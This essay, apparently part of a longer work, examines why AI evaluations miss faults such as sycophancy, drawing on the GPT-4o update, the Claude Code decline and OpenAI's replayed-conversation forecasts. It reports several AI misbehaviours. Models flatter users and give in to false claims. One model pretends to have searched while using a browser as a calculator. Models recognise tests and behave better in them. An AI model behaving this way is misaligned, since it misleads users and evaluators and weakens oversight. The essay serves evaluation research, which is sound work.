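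*Looking Under the Streetlight* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a distant field, where machine-learning models simulate how molecules move. It lists six evaluation habits that let a model match what researchers report while being wrong about what they claim. It names no offending papers because it treats these habits as conventions that researchers inherit from their field.

### What makes a behavior easy to score

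A behavior is easy to score when there is a known right answer, one exchange is enough to show it, the reply is short, a dataset already exists, and a cheap grader can apply the rule. Each of these conditions excludes some kind of complaint.

Tests that require a known right answer leave out complaints about matters of judgment, such as how far a chatbot should side with someone against their sister. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) argue that verifiable answers let developers improve models quickly but concentrate their effort on tasks with a single criterion of success. They also ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins. The complaint "It agrees with me too warmly" is about that boundary, for which there is no answer key.

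A test that stops after one exchange can't detect drift over a long conversation. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. After each reply, another model judged whether the tested model had given in. In one set of 100 conversations, the user's opening question took a stereotype for granted. GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score if the test had ended after five turns, but by turn 25 it had endorsed the stereotype in 20% of the conversations.

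The other chat-trained models also gave in more often as conversations went on. The rate was 0% to 57% within five turns and 20% to 97% within 25, depending on the model and the kind of question. The higher figures include some conversations where the model was wrong from the start. Few real users would invent a new argument 24 times in a row, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet the problem. But they show that a model's first few replies are a poor guide to its later ones. Long conversations also take more computing power to test, because both models have to process the whole history at every turn. Tang and colleagues therefore limited each set to 100 items.

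Short replies leave little room for tone. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free text is more realistic but harder to evaluate. If the colleague had asked the model to reply only "sound" or "risky" to the restaurant plan, a gushing model and a curt one could have given the same answer.

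Existing datasets miss new problems. Prompts collected before chatbots could remember their users won't reveal faults caused by memory. Old data also reflects choices that suited its original purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles larger numbers. Even *SPINE*, which isn't limited to short conversations, takes its opening questions from datasets published in 2020 and 2022.

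A simple grader tends to miss omissions. A program can easily check whether a word is present, but detecting an omission requires knowing what a good reply would have included. Tang and colleagues had this problem even with a language model as the judge. Their main measure counts a model as giving in when it asserts the user's false claim as its own view. A reply can drop the correction without asserting the false claim, so they recorded separately whether the correction was still there.

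Language models are more flexible graders than keyword searches, but they also miss things. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used one to rate chatbots' replies to teenagers with mental-health problems. On 30 sampled items, it agreed exactly with an expert 77% of the time, and most disagreements occurred where the expert had inferred a meaning that was not explicitly stated. Testers who feel that something is off may well be responding to such a meaning. *AICompanionBench* (2026) reports that most studies of language models as safety graders cover a single narrow task and rarely use conversations between people and AI.

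### Counting where researchers look

Bean and colleagues measured how common some of these conveniences are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, a published test that many teams can run on their models. The reviewers recorded how each benchmark chose its items and scored the answers.

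Exact matching, which marks a reply correct only if it is the same as a stored answer, was by far the most common scoring method. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used it at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% included complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request.

Many benchmarks also used convenience samples, which are drawn from whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% relied on these entirely and another 27.0% in part, but elsewhere they give 27.0% as the overall figure, so the true share is between about a quarter and two fifths. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey that still relies on these counts, cautions that this doesn't make every reported difference noise. But readers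 of the other 84% have little help in telling which differences are real.

These figures are a less serious problem for some benchmarks than for others. Exact matching is a sensible way to score arithmetic, and most of the benchmarks in the review measure abilities. Only 8.1% concern alignment, the category closest to behavioral evaluation. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, and it could not include the private tests that companies use to make launch decisions. On 46 papers that the reviewers coded twice, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

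The sample also ends in 2024, before the GPT-4o update. A newer count by Yu and colleagues is closer to the subject and covers 210 AI safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for risks that researchers had defined in advance, 68% used single exchanges, 79% reduced safety mainly to a pass or fail rate, and 89% used fixed data. Only two dealt with dangers that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues describe typical prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement", which is close to a definition of the streetlight effect. They advise treating their counts as rough trends, and the 210 are not a random sample because they stopped adding benchmarks once new ones showed no new patterns. Their categories also differ from those of Bean and colleagues, so it is impossible to tell whether practice has improved since 2024.

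*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 for agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools such as email. Most of these benchmarks run in artificial, closed environments. They also test dangers from outside the agent, such as malicious instructions on a web page, more than dangers within it, such as pursuing the wrong goal. Ease of scoring may be part of the reason. A researcher can plant a malicious instruction and check whether the agent obeys it, but can't plant a bad goal as easily. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, they found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, so a developer's choice of benchmark could determine which model appears safest.

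These counts can't show where the faults are. Yu and colleagues roughly estimated this for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. On one benchmark it refused 85% of prompts about violence and extremism and 81% of those about sexual content, so the two categories looked almost equally safe. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content came up more than seven times as often. Multiplying the share of prompts the model didn't refuse by how often each subject comes up gives 0.12% of all queries for violence and extremism and 1.15% for sexual content, almost a tenfold difference. Real requests may be milder than benchmark prompts, so the percentages are unreliable, but the method could help a team decide where to look next.

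### Why start in the light?

4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physics blog post, argues that scientists, unlike the drunkard searching for his keys under a streetlight, build technology. The spaces they search are too large to explore at random, so they need new ideas and equipment first. A drunkard in the same position would have to invent night-vision goggles, and a well-lit street is a good place to work on them.

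Sycophancy research has partly followed this path. Tang and colleagues built their 25-turn test on an earlier five-turn one and reused its scenarios to compare results. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues have made simulated conversations routine on a much larger scale, running 48,540 of them with ten models. They used a language model as the grader, and its verdicts matched those of most experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed. But each conversation lasts only six turns, and GPT-5.6 Terra didn't begin to endorse stereotypes until after turn five. Replaying real conversations is another way to search more widely.

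New tools can also change what people choose to study. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011) examined which human proteins appear in scientific papers. Evidence linking a protein to a disease drew researchers' attention but was not always enough, and the availability of research tools mattered more. Scientists became much more willing to study neglected proteins once tools appeared. If developers behave the same way, a tester's complaint may not change what they test until someone builds a practical way to check for the problem.

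Finding something promising where it is easy to look can also discourage people from exploring further. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were sometimes told the value of an attractive project that was not the best one available. This information lowered participants' earnings and led to fewer breakthroughs, because more people left the exploring to others. In research on the genetics of disease, the same team found that diseases with promising early targets were 16 percentage points less likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where early efforts had failed. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it. Similarly, a benchmark that reliably separates good models from bad ones could keep researchers working on the behavior it measures, with each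 company hoping that another will pay for the long conversations.

### How much a clean result is worth

An invented case shows how starting with the easy search can be right and still mislead. A developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a certain kind of fault. If the fault exists, there is a 20% chance it lies in an area that is easy to test, where a scored test would find it 90% of the time. There is an 80% chance it lies elsewhere, where open-ended reading of conversations would find it only 10% of the time. Neither method works outside its own area, and neither raises false alarms.

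If there is a fault, the test has an 18% chance of finding it (0.2 × 0.9) and the reading has an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1). A developer with time for only one search should therefore run the test, which is probably also cheaper, even though the fault is four times as likely to lie where the test doesn't look.

A clean result would lower the chance of a fault only from 50% to 45%. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 500 would have the fault, and in 100 of those it would lie in the area that is easy to score. The test would catch 90 of those 100. Of the 910 models with clean results, 410 would still have the fault.

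| | Before any search | After a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a fault | 50% | 45% |
| It has a fault in the easy area | 10% | 1% |
| It has a fault elsewhere | 40% | 44% |
| Another test of the easy area would find a fault | 9% | 1% |
| One open-ended reading would find a fault | 4% | 4.4% |

The last two rows start at half of 18% and 8% because half of the models have no fault to find. After one clean test, the reading is the better search. Its chance of success has even risen slightly, although a fault has become less likely overall. As a search goes on without success, the next step can become more promising while the search as a whole becomes less so. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) analyzed this pattern, which many people find counterintuitive, in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. A developer who responds to a clean test by writing more items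 of the same kind is making the drunkard's mistake, even though the first test was a good choice.

The more serious error is to conclude from the clean result that there is no fault. The result is evidence of absence, but it is weak. The common motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong where evidence only makes something more or less likely, the kind of case that the philosopher Christopher Stephens examines. If 90% of the chance of a fault had been in the easy area instead of 20%, the same clean result would have lowered the chance of a fault from 50% to 16%. The developer can't learn from the test which situation applies.

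Doubling the test's coverage would help more than catching every fault in the easy area. If the test caught all the faults there instead of 90% of them, a clean result would still leave a 44% chance of a fault. If it still caught 90% but covered twice as much of the space where the fault might be, the chance would fall to 39%. Open-ended reading could bring it below 10%, but that would take 21 readings that found nothing, assuming each had an independent 10% chance of finding the fault. The same reader going through similar conversations would probably keep missing the fault for the same reason.

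## The McNamara fallacy: treating the unscored as unimportant

Complaints from open-ended reading of a model's outputs usually have no number attached, so someone has to decide how much weight to give them relative to the scores. OpenAI had to make this decision about its GPT-4o update and relied on the scores.

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich described how such decisions go wrong in "The New Odds", a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on October 15, 1971, and in an article for *Sales Management* a month later. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Next, they disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number. Then they presume it can't be very important, which Yankelovich called "blindness". Finally, they say it doesn't exist, which he called "suicide".

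Yankelovich named the mistake after Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968 and previously an executive at Ford. He thought McNamara's methods had strengths but objected to people applying them too literally. Most later writers connect the name with the Vietnam War, but a reader of the newsletter sketchplanations commented that Yankelovich's article traced the idea to his work with Ford while McNamara was there. The comment is weak evidence, though a Ford origin would suit an audience of sales executives.

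### What McNamara knew in Vietnam

One famous story makes McNamara appear to have taken all four steps. In early 1962 he was listing measures for following the war when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, reportedly told him that the list lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara wrote it down in pencil, then erased it with a sarcastic remark about measuring it. George Ball, who argued against the war inside the Johnson administration, recalled that McNamara would "shoot me down in flames" with statistics (quoted in Santel, 2025, *McNamara at War*, a review of a biography).

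Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, disputes the common claim that the US Army measured progress only by "body counts", the number of enemy dead. Headquarters staff also tracked village security, the training of South Vietnamese troops, economic projects and, later in the war, the attitudes of rural people, which was the factor Lansdale had said was missing. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, who relies largely on Daddis, counts more than 180 measures. According to History News Network's *Judging What's Vital*, one system for rating villages produced about 90,000 pages of reports a month, and the staff put less effort into analyzing data than into collecting it.

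Some of these numbers were impressions recorded as scores. The village ratings depended on the judgment of more than 250 American district advisers, most of whom knew little of the language or culture.

CNA, an American defense research organization, concludes that the emphasis on numbers left no room for qualitative judgment. History News Network judges the officers less harshly. It says most of them knew that morale and political will mattered, but reported what they could count because their superiors wanted reports of progress.

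McNamara had doubts. At a White House meeting on December 18, 1965, President Johnson asked whether victory was uncertain no matter what the military did. "That's right," McNamara said. "We have been too optimistic." In Stanford's *Examining Robert McNamara's double life* (2025), the biographer Philip Taubman says that McNamara urged escalation in mid-1965 and concluded within months that the United States could not win militarily. He stayed on partly out of loyalty to Johnson and partly because he feared that communism would spread. According to Publishers Weekly's *McNamara at War*, he kept citing misleading statistics in public to show that the war was going well. He seems to have known about problems that the statistics didn't show, and to have acted for years as if they mattered little.

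*In Retrospect*, the 1995 memoir that former defense secretary McNamara wrote with VanDemark, defends the body count with the rule that "things you can count, you ought to count". General William Westmoreland, the American commander, wanted to inflict losses faster than the enemy could replace them, and he needed an estimate of the dead to tell whether he was succeeding. In the spring of 1967, Westmoreland believed he had achieved this. The CIA disagreed, and McNamara later accepted that it had been right.

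Askonas judges that headquarters' count was off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, so the count was probably not the main error. American commanders were much more wrong about how many losses their enemy would accept and how well it could limit those losses by choosing when to fight.

### How a missing score becomes a missing problem

People deciding whether to launch an AI model commit the McNamara fallacy when they give no weight to something important about the model because it has no score, and then take the lack of a score as a sign that nothing is wrong.

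Every model has qualities that nobody has scored, so a missing score is not a mistake in itself. Giving those qualities no weight is riskier than it looks, because it means assuming that they haven't changed. Call the measured gain from an update *s* and the change in everything unmeasured *u*. The update is worth launching if *s* + *u* is above zero, but a team that ignores *u* will launch whenever *s* is above zero. Such a launch is a mistake only if an unmeasured loss exceeds the measured gain, which may be rare. After a run of good launches, the team may come to believe that *u* really is zero and dismiss a tester's objection as noise.

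The streetlight effect is an error in where a team looks for problems. A team can avoid it, find the problem, and still commit the McNamara fallacy by leaving the finding out of its decision.

Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Askonas argues that this happened to the body count in the field. Officers usually commanded a unit for six or twelve months, which was too short to build support for a government but long enough to kill enemy soldiers. Their superiors judged them on counts that the officers supplied themselves. In one operation, a division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. Askonas writes that the counts would have remained valuable if headquarters had somehow collected them in secret. Decision-makers can commit the McNamara fallacy even with an accurate number that nobody has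 tried to influence.

Both problems may have affected GPT-4o. Its A/B test relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as its training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well whatever else it had learned. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Trusting the test result over the testers' unease is closer to the McNamara fallacy, though it doesn't fit exactly.

OpenAI had no sycophancy score, which fits the fallacy. But it had researchers working on related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance, so it hadn't dismissed the whole subject as unimportant. It also gave the testers' views some weight, since it considered holding back the update. And nobody is on record as saying that the model must be fine because no sycophancy score showed a problem.

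OpenAI describes a decision in which good results on other tests counted against the testers. Its offline evaluations could not catch sycophancy, so their results would have been much the same whether the testers were right or wrong. Those results were a reason to think the model was good at mathematics or coding, but they had no bearing on the complaint.

### Users' ratings and users' interests

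The A/B test may have been misleading about sycophancy, because people tend to like being flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what this person had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either approve or disapprove of their actions.

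Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it, by about 13% in the live chats. An A/B test could measure these reactions, but it would miss that the same people also became surer they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends in other ways.

| Effect of approving replies, compared with disapproving ones | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
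|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

The participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologized. Nobody independent judged who was at fault in the live chats either, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The largest caveat for launch decisions is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. They compared approval with disapproval, a wider gap than the one between two versions of ChatGPT.

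In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers also varied the tone, making some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make repairs, but the approval did change their judgment. The invented tester who complained that the model agreed too *warmly* could therefore be right that something is wrong with the model but mistaken in thinking that its warmth does the harm.

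A good A/B result can make such a worry more serious. Suppose that a company, after hearing from its testers, puts the chance that an update is harmfully sycophantic at 30%. Suppose also that the A/B test would come back positive 80% of the time if the update is harmfully sycophantic and 60% of the time if it isn't. A positive result then raises the chance of harmful sycophancy to 36% (0.24 / 0.66). The result is still good news in other ways, because users may also prefer the update for being more useful.

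### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A year after the GPT-4o update, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, complained for weeks about a decline that the company's checks did not at first show. They said the tool felt less intelligent, forgot things, repeated itself and used up their usage limits too fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models.

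On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. A company looking only at usage data could have concluded that they were satisfied. Anthropic listened to the complaints and reversed the change on April 7, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

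On March 26, the company released a change that should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it instead deleted the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude Code kept working but steadily lost the record of why it had made its choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on April 10.

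In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reported having 11 of these idle sessions open and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in recently started ones, although Anthropic described them as a corner case.

The last change came on April 16, with the new model Opus 4.7. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

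Only some of this matches the McNamara fallacy. Anthropic had measured a small loss from lower effort and thought the extra speed was worth it, so the dispute was about how much a known loss mattered. The tests did not cover the idle-session bug. A broader set of tests could detect the harm from the word limits, which is an argument for more scoring. The complaints were also mostly about how well the tool worked and only partly about how it tended to behave.

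Anthropic's messages to its customers show most clearly the step from "no bad score" to "no problem". The company began investigating in early March, but found the reports hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Meanwhile, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit".

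At least one user measured the decline that users felt in Claude Code before Anthropic did. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions a model takes through other software. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it toward editing it immediately, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms Laurenzo found are consistent with it. The evidence came from records of real work, so Laurenzo didn't have to invent test prompts.

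Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually release any change that might make the model less intelligent. It is also improving its automated code review, after Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug in a retrospective check and Opus 4.6 did not. Most of these measures are better tests. The company said users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples, but it didn't say how it would handle a large number of vague complaints next time.

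### When complaints are a poor guide

Companies have good reasons not to act on every complaint, but counting only the total can hide a real problem. Suppose a tool has a million users, and about 1,000 of them complain in an ordinary week, give or take 300. A bug then affects 1% of users, and one in fifty of those complains about it. The 200 extra complaints are well within the usual variation, so the company could reasonably overlook them. Sorting the complaints by feature would make the bug obvious, because the 10,000 affected users would normally send about 10 complaints and have now sent about 210.

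People will also complain about updates that improve a model overall. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 benchmark questions, asking each model every question 50 times. Even when the overall score rose, performance got reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions, and when the score fell, it got reliably better on up to 10.7%. A user whose work resembles the questions on which the model got worse has good reason to complain, but the company may still be right to keep the update.

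*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards for AI models are rising, which can make an unchanged model seem worse. This is hard to establish, because a company can alter how it runs a model without renaming it. Of 40 supposedly frozen models the study checked, only 8 met its criterion for stable answer length. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 became about 4% shorter each month. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, but some people who sense a change in a supposedly frozen model may be right.

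During the Claude Code episode, a benchmark score caused a false alarm. In April 2026 the makers of BridgeBench, a coding and hallucination benchmark, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% and called the model "nerfed", slang for deliberately weakened. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized* reports that Paul Calcraft, a computer scientist, objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks included in both runs, the scores had barely changed. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, says the remaining difference was within the normal variability of AI models.

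Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, are harder to classify. They increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product measures showed an immediate problem. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a team with no other duties spent a week testing possible causes one after another, and engineers sorted through more than 100 reports a day. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug in less than 0.25% of sessions could make a reply switch languages partway through. They identified no conclusive large fault and thought changes in how people used the tool were part of the explanation.

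The search missed at least one real fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch explains that Codex was deleting settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. For a minority of users, this made some calculations far slower. In one test, a job took 2.71 seconds instead of about 0.24. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026 and thanked johnzfitch in its release notes. But the faulty version first shipped on October 1, so the fault can't have caused the complaints from September, which still have no known major cause.

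## Whether tests written after one incident catch more than its surface form

Software engineers who fix a bug usually add a test that will fail if the bug returns. Similarly, after a model misbehaves, AI developers often take prompts or transcripts from the incident, add a scoring rule, and run the resulting test on later versions. One clear advantage of such a test over an invented one is that a model has actually failed that way.

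A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, so a test that runs those lines will find it again. A model's tendency to flatter has no such location and can appear in conversations that share no topic or wording.

Chatbots were once notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The surface form of that failure is its wording, topic and format, here a single question about one word, and the tendency is whatever produced the wrong answer. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so their input doesn't directly show how words are spelled, and a model with this weakness could miscount the letters in many other words. If a developer tested only the strawberry question, a model could pass by learning to answer "three" and still miscount letters in other words.

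Models have since become much better at counting letters. According to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, they now almost always get "strawberry" right. Letter counting is still a useful example because it is easy to check. A program can count the letters in any word, so a tester can draw a thousand new words and find out whether a model has learned to count or has only learned one answer. Nobody can generate new tests for flattery, along with their correct grades, in the same way.

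With flattery, the test writer must guess how far the problem extends. After the GPT-4o incident, the narrowest test would repeat the mocking question about a "soggy cereal cafe". A wider test would ask about other silly business ideas, and an even wider one would add other bad plans, such as stopping medication. The widest would cover anything people want to hear, such as that they were right in a quarrel with a sister. Each wider test keeps less of the original conversation and depends more on a theory of what went wrong. If the model praised the cafe because it was playing along with a joke, a test about medication has little to do with the incident.

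### Why one incident may be a poor guide

The argument against incident-derived tests has three premises:

1. An incident shows only one of the many forms that a tendency can take.
2. People who write a test from it copy the features they can see, such as its topic, wording and length.
3. Later models fail in other forms.

If all three are true, the test will mostly catch repeats of the incident and will miss the failures that users meet next.

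How much the first premise matters depends on how much the forms differ in frequency. Suppose a tendency has eight equally common forms and incidents come to light at random. The chance that the next incident has the same form as the last is one in eight. If instead one form accounts for 70% of failures and the other seven share the rest equally, the chance is about 50% (0.7 × 0.7, plus a little for the rare forms). A test copied from one incident could be quite useful in the second case.

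Coverage also grows as incidents accumulate. With eight equally common forms, a team that writes a test after each of ten random incidents will cover about 74% of failures on average, compared with 12.5% after one. But people share the funny and shocking incidents, so the ones that reach a developer aren't a random sample. A team could collect ten tests about absurd business plans and none about a model that quietly takes its user's side in every quarrel.

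The second premise is about a habit, which a careful test writer can resist. Many don't, because the transcript is already there, everyone agrees that its reply was bad, and anyone who changes the topic has to argue again that the new reply is bad.

The third premise is partly true by construction. If a company refuses to release models that fail a test, every failure that reaches users is one the test didn't catch. A critic who looks only at those failures will conclude that the company's tests never work, because the critic doesn't see the failures they prevented. A fair assessment has to compare what a test led the company to expect with what happened, including cases where nothing went wrong.

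### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it.

The researchers began with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet. For each kind they tracked, a language model with fixed instructions marked the replies, and the share of bad ones was their forecast of the rate after release. Once the new model was released, they marked real conversations with it in the same way and compared the two rates.

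The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The method also keeps the earlier part of each conversation, so it may catch replies that go wrong only after an hour of conversation.

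Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a test set OpenAI uses in launch decisions. Its prompts come from real use and had earlier caused a model to misbehave, so the set is close to a large collection of tests drawn from incidents. The researchers made forecasts from it by checking whether the new model failed on these prompts more or less often than the old one.

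Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations predicted it correctly in 12.

The table shows two categories where results on the Challenging Prompts were poor predictors of bad replies in real conversations, and one, hate, where they predicted the direction correctly each time. "Prompts" is the percentage of Challenging Prompts that a model failed, and "use" is the number of bad replies per 100,000 in real conversations.

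| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, prompts | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extremism, use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing, prompts | 1.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing, use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate, prompts | 11.7 | 15.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Hate, use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

Extremism fits the argument from surface form almost perfectly. Every model passed every old prompt, while extremist replies in real use became much more common, though still very rare. For help with violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on old prompts and the rate of harmful replies in real use moved in opposite directions at each release. Even hate, which looks better release by release, shows a split over the whole period. GPT-5.4 failed about half as many of the hate prompts as GPT-5 but produced hateful replies more than three times as often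 in real use. Some of that rise could come from users asking for different things.

Still, the 12-to-7 result is fragile because the whole difference comes from five cases, three in extremism and two in violent wrongdoing. In all three extremism cases the prompts showed no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong forecast. Without extremism, the replayed conversations were right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the prompts did slightly better, with 9 of 14 right against 8 for the replayed conversations.

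The comparison also can't isolate the effect of starting from incidents. OpenAI chose these prompts partly because they were hard, and unusually hard prompts could be a poor guide to ordinary use whether or not they came from incidents. The set draws on many incidents, so a test written after only one might do worse. The comparison covers only prohibited content, such as sexual or violent material, because the researchers had no Challenging Prompts for misbehavior like lying about tools, which is closer to the subtle faults that testers sense.

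Replaying conversations also has serious limits. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2, although they were usually better for the rates that changed most. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blame differences between their simulation and the live product more than changes in what users asked.

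The forecasts also cover only the 20 fixed categories, and sycophancy isn't one of them. The closest are reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional reliance on the model. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate rose to 32.1. A tester who said GPT-5.4 had become too warm might have noticed something the simulation missed.

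The audit for new kinds of misbehavior is meant to fill such gaps. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out if it had been run on the data from that time, and Williams and colleagues know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT across these releases. That counts somewhat against the third premise, because later models mostly failed in familiar categories, even if the prompts were new. But they acknowledge that finding one common behavior is a weak test of an audit.

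How typical the conversations are seems to matter more than how recent they are. In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The failure rates in the replays were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared about as often as in real use, even though the conversations were older than the behavior. The method worked much less well for failures linked to tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat.

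Copying the features of an incident can even be an advantage, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of items from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seemed to rely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. So a team that rewrites a messy transcript as a general question may cover more of the tendency but lose the conditions in which the model failed.

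### One word at the end of a question

Sometimes the feature that matters is a single word. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 45 models 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked about each choice neutrally and again with a bid for agreement, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" The models could answer only yes or no, and Parikh proposed each option in turn so that a preference for one would cancel out.

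Adding "right?" raised agreement by up to 32 percentage points in some models and lowered it by up to 32 in others. Older models tended to agree more when asked to, and newer ones agreed less. The effect changed from +4 to −28 points across generations of GPT models and from +7 to −32 across generations of Claude.

Parikh then replaced "right?" with "maybe?". Agreement rose above the neutral level in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average.

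Suppose a developer noticed that people could get an early model to agree with them by adding "right?", and built a test from those conversations. The newest models would pass it easily, but would still tell a user who says "maybe?" what they want to hear. From the test results, the developer might conclude that models no longer do this, or even that they have become too contrary.

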